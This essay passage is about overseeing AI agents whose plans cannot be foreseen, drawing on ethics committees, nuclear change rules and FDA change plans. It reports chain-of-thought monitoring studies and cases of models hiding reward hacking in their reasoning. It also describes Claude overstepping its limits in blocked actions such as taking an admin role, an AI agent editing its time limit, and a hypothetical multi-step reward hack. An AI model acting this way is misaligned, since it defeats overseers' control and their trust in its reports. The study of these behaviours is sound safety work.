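Sbaraini, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *How to do a grounded theory study*, had a much easier time with a study that was just as open-ended. They wanted to know why Australian dental practices had adopted a programme to prevent tooth decay so unevenly, with many dentists still drilling and filling. They used grounded theory, in which researchers analyse each batch of interviews before deciding whom to interview next and what to ask.

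In their application to the University of Sydney's committee, the researchers explained that the design would evolve and that they expected to submit further applications as the plan changed. They included a long list of possible interview questions and ways of recruiting people. They repeated the explanation in each further application, and the committee approved every modification without difficulty. Participants could withdraw at any time.

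The two cases don't test the two approaches fairly, because interviewing a dentist is less risky than filming someone in an emergency department, and a committee has good reason to worry about patients who may be too ill to refuse. Both accounts also come from the researchers, so the committees' side is missing. Still, the Sydney committee could review the study again whenever it changed, which isn't possible with only a list of predicted risks. In *Health Systems Research in a Complex and Rapidly Changing Context*, MacGregor and Bloom (2016) recommend a similar arrangement for research on health reforms with unpredictable outcomes, with reviews at key points during the research and a say for the people whom the changes are most likely to affect.

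Stevenson and colleagues would rather have committees judge how well researchers think about ethical problems than how many they can list. This makes sense when the committee knows something about the researchers and can question them. It would be a poor test for an AI agent, which could write thoughtfully about the risks of its plan and then ignore them.

Having to go back for approval can also make researchers miss opportunities. Yassi, Spiegel and colleagues (2016) note in *Ethics in Community-University-Artist Partnered Research* that researchers sometimes get an unexpected chance to film an artistic process or talk to people at an arts show, but strictly speaking have to pass it up if they don't already have approval.

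The Australian researchers could keep going back to the committee because they worked slowly, spending a month on analysis between their first two rounds of interviews. An agent revises its plan much faster, and an approver who has to consider every revision will probably stop reading them. The long list in the researchers' original application is a more useful example for agents, because it let the committee consider many possible changes at once.

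### Consent to a harm that nobody has foreseen

Participants in a trial sign up for it, but a new technology can affect people who never agreed to it. Van de Poel argues that introducing a technology that people have little experience operating amounts to an experiment on society. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma this poses. Early on, people can still change the technology but don't know what it will do. Once they know, it is often too entrenched to change easily.

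Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology gradually and learn from what happens, under 16 conditions based on four principles of medical ethics:

- **Avoiding harm.** First try other reasonable ways to learn about the risks. Monitor the data and the risks while protecting privacy. Be able and willing to adapt or stop. Contain the risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, avoid getting locked in to the technology, and don't undermine society's resilience.
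- **Doing good.** Have reasonable grounds to expect a social benefit, and make clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment.
- **Respecting autonomy.** Inform the people affected, get approval from democratically legitimate bodies, give those people influence over the experiment, and let them withdraw.
- **Justice.** Protect vulnerable people or make sure that they benefit, share hazards and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or compensate for it.

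Most of these conditions concern arrangements an approver can inspect before the work starts. Some still depend on a forecast, since containing a risk requires some idea of where it could spread. Many are also matters of degree, so two approvers could accept all 16 and still disagree about whether a pilot in one town is cautious enough.

The list leaves out informed consent, at least in its usual form. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, had proposed it as the main test for experiments of this kind. Van de Poel objects that the information a rational person would need may not exist. A volunteer can weigh a known 1% risk of kidney damage, but not a harm that no one has thought of. Many of the risks are also collective, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. If everyone nearby must consent, any one resident can veto the plant, however much it would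 benefit everyone else.

People can arguably consent to a procedure without knowing its outcome. A patient who agrees to exploratory surgery doesn't know what the surgeon will find, but does know who will operate and roughly what the surgeon may do. A participant in an experiment can likewise understand that some risks are unknown and know who will watch for them, who will pay for treatment and how to leave. Under the conditions on autonomy, a legitimate body similarly approves the experiment on everyone's behalf, and individuals keep some influence and a way out.

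This seems right, but the consent protects people only as far as they can withdraw. Someone who regrets agreeing to an interview can stop talking, but a volunteer can't withdraw from a drug that is already in the bloodstream, and the neighbours of a chemical plant can withdraw only by moving house. The right to withdraw can also be weaker than it appears. In the emergency department study, patients who withdrew could have their data removed too, but the committee told the researchers to retain the data in case of a relevant legal complaint.

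People affected by an AI agent may not know there is anything to leave. If an agent merges two customer databases and mixes up the billing records, the customers haven't consented to the plan or to a procedure for handling mistakes. The company approved the plan on their behalf, but a company isn't a democratically legitimate body, and consent from the agent's user can't make up for the customers' lack of consent.

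### Why an agent's trail is not yet a method

An agent usually leaves a detailed log of its actions, but the log often isn't enough to check how the work was done. Passi and Singh, who work with the research institute Data & Society, show why in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks.

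The goal-plan-execution gap is the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent can misread the goal when it makes the plan, and it can make further mistakes when it carries the plan out. One agent had to analyse the movements of fruit flies while a small light went on and off. The laboratory usually calculates an average speed for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group.

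That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's numbers fell within the permitted error and would have passed a check of the output alone. The team found the problem only when they reviewed the agent's method. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer on the next video if the chosen fly were unusually slow.

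Passi and Singh describe a method as an agreed and often validated way of doing a task, which lets other people trust, reproduce or contest the result. An agent may take shortcuts and make substitutions that nobody agreed to. A complete log would record that the agent used one fly, but someone has to know that it should have used them all.

Someone checking a log also has to find the relevant line. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long, about the length of a research paper.

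The laboratory's lead researcher checks an analysis using a few well-chosen cues. For example, a fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so a plot of their positions should show two lines rising and falling in opposition. If it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it misses small errors. For instance, the programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

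These stories come from one laboratory, so they don't show how often agents take such shortcuts. They do suggest that novel strategies are harder to check. The researchers could recognise the fly shortcut because their field already had a method for the task. There is no agreed method for a strategy that no human has tried, so an approver can only check its familiar parts. For the database merge, the approver might check that every customer appears exactly once and that the unpaid bills add up to the same total as before.

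### Rewarding sound steps

If training had rewarded the agent only for its final numbers, the fly shortcut would have received the full reward. Developers can instead reward each step of the work. In a math problem, a person or another model judges whether each line follows from the lines before it. Developers can then score the whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps rated at 98% give 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If one of those steps is instead rated at 10%, the score drops to about 8%, even if the final answer is correct.

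Summarizing earlier research in *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that supervising steps worked better than supervising results for mathematical reasoning. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because a grader can tell whether each line follows without knowing where the proof is going.

In most other work, judging whether a step is sound can require forecasting whether it will help. A grader who scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time would probably have marked down Move 37. Step rewards are safer for enforcing rules that a grader can apply without judging the strategy. The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, once hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A grader could penalise that step without judging whether the experiment was promising.

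### How well written reasoning records what a model does

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This could be a better record of method than a log because it may show why the agent took a step. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says reading it could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In an earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o successfully monitored the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking by reading its reasoning. This is encouraging for approvers, who may also be weaker than the agent they oversee.

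Passi and Singh are more sceptical, and regard a chain of thought as unstable evidence, often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. But they describe it as an explanation that a model gives after the task. Reasoning that a model writes before the task can more reasonably be treated as a record of how it did the work, provided that the model actually uses that reasoning.

One way to check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to remove a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports this test on 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time, so it seems that much of the written reasoning did not affect the answer. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, removing a step changed the answer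 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks. The test is a little unfair to the general-purpose models because some of the tasks were easy, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and a model may not need written steps for those.

Another test is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and an accurate record of its reasoning would mention the hint. Young ran this test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of influenced answers. Earlier research found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

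These percentages are fairly rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the rates differ much more between models, so an approver can't assume one model's reasoning is as informative as another's.

It also matters which text the approver reads. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases and finds that they diverged in 55.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest score for acknowledging hints in Young's study, yet its reasoning and answers diverged in 92.5% of cases. An approver who reads only the agent's summary could therefore miss a shortcut that the agent openly described in its reasoning.

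### When training penalises the record

If the reasoning reveals shortcuts, it is tempting to penalise the model for writing about them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

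A rough calculation shows how misleading the record had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase applies to all shortcuts. It would then take 126 at the end. It would mention about 80 of them, down from about 89, and leave out about 46, up from 11. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would see a 10% drop, even though the total had risen by 26%.

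*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A process record becomes less useful once training rewards the proposer for how the record looks. Similarly, a committee that treats every unpredicted risk as evidence of bad research will teach applicants to write longer lists of risks, whether or not they have thought harder about the risks.

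The damage is not always this clear. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) describes similar accidents in the training of several OpenAI models. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects harder to measure, and it expects that strong enough pressure would cause a loss. Redwood Research mostly agrees in its outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). The amount of pressure probably matters, and the type of task may too. Even Google's model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

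Reasoning can also become obscure when nobody penalises it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that this happened in some experiments that rewarded only task success, and got worse when training also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor. But an extra reward for reasoning that is informative about the output kept the reasoning useful to monitors and eliminated or substantially reduced reward hacking. This kind of reward doesn't favour innocent-looking reasoning, which may be why it avoids Google's problem.

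An approver can't tell from a chain of thought whether training has shaped it in this way, and the developer may not know either. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake. Later models could partly inherit the habit if developers begin training them on the affected models' reasoning.

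Approvers should therefore ask developers whether any reward depended on the written reasoning, and treat "not as far as we know" as a weak answer. They can also compare the reasoning with a log that a separate system keeps. In the fly experiment, such a log would show that the agent used data from only one fly, regardless of what it wrote about its method.

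## Setting boundaries within which changes need no new approval

An agent's user can't consider every revision of a plan, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar problem. Nuclear plants constantly rewrite procedures and replace worn parts and obsolete instruments. If the NRC had to approve each change, it would have time for little else, so it sets a boundary in advance. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a plant change its equipment or procedures, or run a new test or experiment, without NRC approval unless doing so meets one of eight criteria.

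### The eight criteria

The starting point is the plant's safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the design and shows how the plant would cope with a range of accidents. The owner needs a licence amendment before making a change that alters the operating limits written into the licence, or that would do any of the following:

1. Make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent.
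2. Make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely.
3. Make the radiation dose from an accident in the report more than minimally worse.
4. Make the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse.
5. Create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report.
6. Create the possibility of an equipment malfunction with a different result from any in the report.
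7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel.
8. Depart from the methods of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

Plant staff first screen each proposal to see whether it could harm anything the plant's safety analysis report relies on. If it could, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016) counts about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor per year, or 49,000 in total nationwide. NRC staff estimated that the criteria alone lead to about one licence amendment request per site every ten years. A site with two reactors would therefore do some 9,500 screenings and 100 evaluations for each such request.

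For radiation doses, "more than minimal" has a numerical meaning, which the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the notice that introduced the present criteria, explains with examples. If D is the calculated dose from an accident, L the legal limit and G a lower guideline value for that accident, a change that adds ΔD needs no approval when

ΔD ≤ 0.1 × (L − D) and D + ΔD ≤ G

For an accident while handling fuel, L is 300 rem to the thyroid (the rem is a unit of radiation dose) and G is 75 rem. A plant at 25 rem may increase the dose by up to 27.5 rem, to 52.5, without approval, so a change that would raise it to 65 rem needs approval.

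But each change moves the starting point for the next one. The same plant could go from 25 to 50 rem with one change and then to 65 with another, because the second change has its own allowance of 25 rem. A company can't split one modification in two to get a second allowance, because the NRC's guidance for inspectors, *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), treats changes that depend on each other as one. Unrelated changes can still add up, but the guideline of 75 rem limits the total, however many steps the plant took to get there.

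### Imagining an accident that has never happened

Criteria 5 and 6 deal with novelty. Before 1999, a plant needed approval for a change if a new type of accident "may be created". The NRC replaced this with "would create", so that a company would not have to prove that its change made no new type of accident possible. The company now needs an amendment only if someone could reasonably conclude that the change makes one possible. This is sensible, since nobody can prove that none is possible, but it lets a company make a change without approval when the change creates a danger nobody has thought of.

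The 2001 guidance narrows criterion 5 further by leaving out accidents that would require several independent failures at once. Within those limits, the NRC expects evaluators to explore the question "what would happen if...".

Criterion 6 depends on a malfunction's result, not its cause. Suppose a plant replaces the analogue controls on two cooling pumps with digital ones. If one controller freezes, its pump stops. The safety report already covers a stopped pump, so this new cause doesn't meet criterion 6, though it might make a malfunction more likely and so meet criterion 2. But if both controllers run the same faulty software, both pumps could stop at once, and the report may not cover that. An engineer who has dealt with shared software bugs is probably more likely to think of this than one who has worked only with analogue controls.

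An engineer can apply the boundary without predicting what a change will do, but still has to imagine what it could do. People can imagine a new failure fairly well when it resembles an old one. But if a harm is as unfamiliar as ozone damage was in 1930, even a careful engineer will answer no to both questions, and the change will go ahead without new approval.

### What went wrong at San Onofre

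The San Onofre plant in California had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes and boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbines. In 2010 and 2011 the owner, Southern California Edison, replaced all four generators at an expected cost of about $680 million. It sought the NRC's approval for some related changes to the plant's operating limits, but concluded under Section 50.59 that the replacement itself did not need approval.

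On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, an internal NRC review by Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015). The condition of the tubes was more worrying. More than 100 in that reactor's generators had worn by rubbing against each other, and eight of them failed pressure tests, which meant those eight could have failed in some accidents. Edison retired both reactors in June 2013.

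The flow of steam had made the tubes vibrate until they hit each other. The NRC (2012) blamed manufacturing issues and computer modelling that had poorly predicted conditions inside the generators.

Officials disagree about whether Edison should have asked for approval. Dapas and colleagues say that no amendment was necessary, because nobody had recognised the design flaw and so the evaluation under Section 50.59 could not consider it. They add that the section isn't a procedure for checking designs. Separate quality rules require owners to check designs, and Edison had broken those rules. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office thought that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The acting head of the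 NRC's reactor office said he couldn't tell, because there might be gaps in what Edison had screened.

Dapas and colleagues seem right about the purpose of the rule, but this is not very reassuring, because designers can't use the criteria to catch a flaw they don't know about. A proposal within the boundary also avoids a full review by outsiders who might notice the flaw. We can't know whether they would have noticed this one. The former deputy head was speaking with hindsight, and NRC reviewers might have accepted the same faulty model. Edison's choice was common. By 2014, 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had replaced them under Section 50.59, and only six replacements had followed a licence amendment.

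Edison's evaluation had other weaknesses. NRC inspectors reviewed it in 2009 as part of a sample of 35 items and found no problems, but the Inspector General later found that Edison's screening had omitted changes to at least 14 calculation methods in the safety report. Edison had also switched computer programs and treated this as a change within a method, while the NRC considered it a change of method, which has to meet a different test. The NRC called this a minor violation and thought it unlikely that the switch would have needed approval. Edison's classification of the switch had no bearing on the leak, but it shows that a company decides how to classify its own changes even though it benefits from staying inside the boundary.

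A boundary also depends on an accurate description of the starting point. NRC staff noted that over 25 years Edison had made many changes to its steam generators that the safety report did not reflect. Plants must send the NRC regular updates to these reports, but the Inspector General found that project managers in two NRC branches had reviewed only five of 21 recent updates within the 90-day target, and had taken more than a year to review nine of them.

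### How well the NRC supervises the rule

In the 2016 audit, which looked at the NRC's supervision more broadly, staff said the guidance was hard for less experienced inspectors, partly because it did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase in the likelihood of accidents. One inspector with over ten years' experience went back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The NRC official responsible for the process was unaware of most of these complaints and considered the guidance the best in existence.

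Plants must also send the NRC a summary of their evaluations at least every two years. The NRC decided to stop reviewing them from October 2016 because it judged that inspections gave it enough oversight. Inspectors only look at samples, so most decisions made within the boundary probably never get an outside review.

The eight criteria were still in force in July 2026, and the rule listed no amendment after December 2024. In July 2026 the NRC proposed changing the section as part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* describes two changes. Plants could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also make some changes to their methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopt an acceptable programme for testing those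 methods. *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* reports that the NRC expected to issue a final rule in December. As late as 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order.

Numerical estimates could make "minimal" less vague, but a risk model includes only the accidents someone has put into it. The second change seems riskier. Edison's model was wrong and its own checks did not catch the error, so a lot would depend on how good the new testing programmes are.

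### Approving a list of changes in advance

An approver can also list the changes it will allow. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical software that uses AI, such as a program that checks scans for signs of disease. The maker may want to retrain the program as new data comes in, but a significant change would normally need a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

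The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts. The first describes each planned modification precisely enough for the maker to test it, and explains whether it will apply to every copy of the software or differ between hospitals. The second is a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set criteria and release the update. If a modification fails its tests, the maker should not release it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification, including how the modifications affect one another and their combined effects.

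That last part requires only a fairly narrow forecast, because the maker knows what kind of change it is making. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker could plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. If the software later turned out to be able to predict instability 15 minutes ahead as well, the maker could not add that claim under the plan.

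A novel strategy will usually fall outside a list of pre-approved changes, because nobody could have described it in advance. It then goes back to the approver, which is the safe outcome, but the approver still has to decide whether to approve it. The plans are also too new for there to be much evidence on whether products that use them stay safe.

### Whether outside approval makes software changes safer

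Letting people make changes without outside approval would be risky if that approval prevented many failures. The best-known evidence on whether it does comes from surveys of software professionals. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports that teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, released software less often and took longer to restore service after a failure. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report also found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failures.

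However, these surveys can't show what effect outside approval has. Respondents estimated their own failure rates, and they were not a random sample of the industry. Organisations with riskier systems may also require more approvals, which could hide a benefit. A failure rate also counts a broken web page the same as a day of lost payments, so it would hardly change if an approval board prevented only the rare disasters. The surveys are a reasonable argument against making outsiders approve every routine change, but they provide little evidence about a change as large as a new set of steam generators.

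### Standing rules for an agent

Users of Claude Code can set boundaries too. When the agent asks permission to run a command, the user can approve it once or write a standing rule that allows all commands of that kind. Many of these rules are so broad that they hardly limit the agent. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system). It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. These two permissions are much the same in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger.

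Among users of a programming agent, 62% had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Southern California Edison at least had to explain in writing why it was inside the boundary, whereas these users can widen theirs with one click, usually while doing something else.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because users can review the edits later. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the check unless a narrow standing rule already allows them. The check suspends the widest standing rules while it is running.

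More than twenty rules define what the check blocks by default. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (for example, by turning off logs), and acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source. They also cover skipping a review and interfering with other people's work. By default, the check treats only the user's current project as trusted.

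The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to cause a bad decision. If the agent writes a program and runs it, the check evaluates what the program does. It also examines any task the agent gives to a second agent, because the second agent would otherwise treat the task as the user's request.

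Anthropic describes three actions that the check stopped inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
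- A user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

Claude then found a safer way or asked the user. Anthropic selected these successes, so they don't show how often the check fails. An early version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. That version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but this low rate of false alarms came with more misses. A faster, more cautious first stage, used on its own, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones.

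In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since improved the check with help from the safety company Apollo Research, cutting its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

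### Harm made of permitted steps

In all three incidents, a single action crossed the boundary. A boundary is much less useful when each action is permitted but the actions together cause harm.

Suppose a library asks an agent to shorten the queues for reserved books. The agent may notify readers by email or by post, and it may hold a book for collection for one to ten days. Librarians have used all these settings before without trouble. Twenty people are waiting for the library's only copy of a popular novel. Each would keep it for three weeks, so the queue would take 420 days to clear.

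The agent switches to postal notices, which take two days to arrive, and holds each book for one day. Every reservation lapses before the reader hears about it, and the book passes to the next person. The queue empties in 20 days without anyone reading the novel.

Neither setting breaks a rule. A one-day hold is long enough for many readers who get an email, and a letter works well with a ten-day hold. A check like Claude Code's might find nothing to block either, since the agent has deleted no files, contacted nobody except the library's readers and changed only two settings, which a librarian could change back. Farquhar and colleagues describe this kind of multi-step reward hacking.

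The librarians could write the limits without forecasting the length of the queue, which is the main attraction of a boundary. But they assumed that settings that were safe separately would be safe together. With 20 kinds of permitted action, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before considering the order, which is more than anyone will review.

People who propose changes face the same gaps in the criteria, but they seldom search for them. An engineer at a nuclear plant has little to gain from a combination of changes that passes all eight criteria but damages the reactor, and would usually notice if a plan defeated its own purpose. An agent rewarded for shorter queues, however, may try thousands of combinations in a simulation and keep the one that scores best. That combination may pass the criteria and still do harm, even if the agent intends none, and a more capable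 agent will be better at finding such combinations.

The library could fix this problem with a rule that readers must have three days to collect a book after the notice arrives, but someone has to think of that rule first. A limit on the total effect, like the ceiling of 75 rem at a nuclear plant, requires less foresight. The library could allow no more than ten lapsed reservations a week without knowing which settings might cause them. But this limit protects readers only from the harm that the library counts. If the agent may also choose the edition, it could clear the queue by sending everyone the Norwegian translation, even readers who don't know Norwegian.

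## Requiring that the step can be undone

The library's agent caused harm by changing two settings, which a librarian could change back in a minute. When a step is that easy to undo, the approver doesn't have to foresee every harm, as long as someone notices any harm that occurs and restores what was there before. This makes reversibility attractive when nobody can predict a plan's result, but changing the settings back doesn't make up for the weeks readers had already spent waiting in a queue for nothing.

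### Why irreversible steps cost more than they seem to

Economists worked out the basic argument in 1974. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied the development of wild land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Someone who leaves a forest standing can still build the road later, but someone who fells it can't respond to news that the forest was worth more. A calculation that only compares average benefits with average costs ignores this difference, so it favours irreversible projects too often, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

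Suppose a plan gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so approving it today is better than never approving it. If waiting a year would reveal which result to expect, the approver could wait and go ahead only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting is therefore worth 6 more than approving now, minus any loss from the delay. Economists call this 6 the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

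This argument is well supported when the choice is a single yes or no, but it can fail when people also choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails in that case if people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later, though it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

People may also learn nothing by waiting if, as with Move 37, the result appears only after someone acts. For plans like that, a reversible step lets people learn without committing.

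### Undoing depends on noticing

Suppose nobody can learn the result of the same plan in advance, but people can reverse it, which cuts the loss from 20 to 2 whenever someone notices it. If d is the probability of noticing, the plan's expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (2d + 20(1 − d)) = 1 + 5.4d

The plan is worth 6.4 if someone always notices, almost as much as if the result were known beforehand. That falls to 1 if nobody ever notices, the same as if the plan could not be undone.

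Restoring the earlier state can also fail. If it works with probability r, and a failed attempt leaves the full loss, the value is 1 + 5.4dr. When d and r are both 0.8, the value is about 4.5.

False alarms also lower the expected value. Reversing a good result by mistake turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 2, so if this happens to a fraction f of good results, the expected value falls by 0.7 × 12 × f, or 8.4f. An approver who catches half the bad results but also reverses a third of the good ones ends up with about 0.9, which is worse than being unable to undo the step. Approvers are especially likely to make this mistake with novel strategies. A nervous supervisor who could have taken back Move 37 might well have done so long before it paid off.

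### Collingridge's case for correctable decisions

David Collingridge, who described the dilemma of controlling new technology, thought people should stop trying to forecast its effects and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, which says a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage quickly and cheaply. The first condition corresponds to a high d in the formula, and the others to cutting the loss from 20 to 2.

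Collingridge held that people can judge how hard a technology will be to undo from the technology itself, without knowing how it will turn out. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list four warning signs: a long lead time, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. A country with many small power stations can change course more easily than one with a few huge ones, though it gives up some economies of scale. When nobody knows what a remedy would cost, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they have to be abandoned.

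Croy objects that flexibility is expensive and that nobody can decide how much to pay for without a forecast. In 1908, people could not have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because they did not foresee the pollution and had no means to measure it. Mistakes may also be rare or trivial. And when the need is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility.

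The worked example supports Croy here. Its figure of 5.4 comes from an assumed chance and size of loss. If the possible loss were 3 instead of 20, the ability to undo would add only 0.3d. But an approver can use the warning signs to compare two versions of a plan without estimating the value of either. The objection is also weakest where undoing is cheap. Most companies can keep last week's copy of a database for so little money that they hardly need to estimate the chance of needing it.

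Croy proposes that when people know very little about a technology, they should pursue several options and make sure some of them are easy to correct.

### Measuring reversibility in toy worlds

Around 2018, AI researchers tried to turn reversibility into a formula that an agent could apply to its own actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising an agent for putting situations out of reach. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with every step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. If the agent is in state s and the baseline for comparison is s′, the penalty is

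d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x in the set S of possible states. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, and the designer chooses β to make it more or less cautious.

For example, a robot in a room with two vases can stand in either of two places, and each vase is whole or broken, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. If travel time is ignored, R is 1 for a state the robot can reach and 0 for one it can't. While both vases are whole, the robot can reach all eight states. After it breaks one vase it can reach four, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach two, so the penalty is 6/8 = 0.75. Walking across the room adds no penalty because it doesn't change which states the robot can reach.

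Breaking the second vase adds half as much to the penalty as breaking the first, and with more vases, each breakage would add half as much as the one before. A robot that has already broken several would have little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that future work could give more weight to the states that people value, which might help.

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent took the short route without a penalty and the long route with the relative reachability penalty. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because both routes made an exact return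 impossible and so received the maximum penalty.

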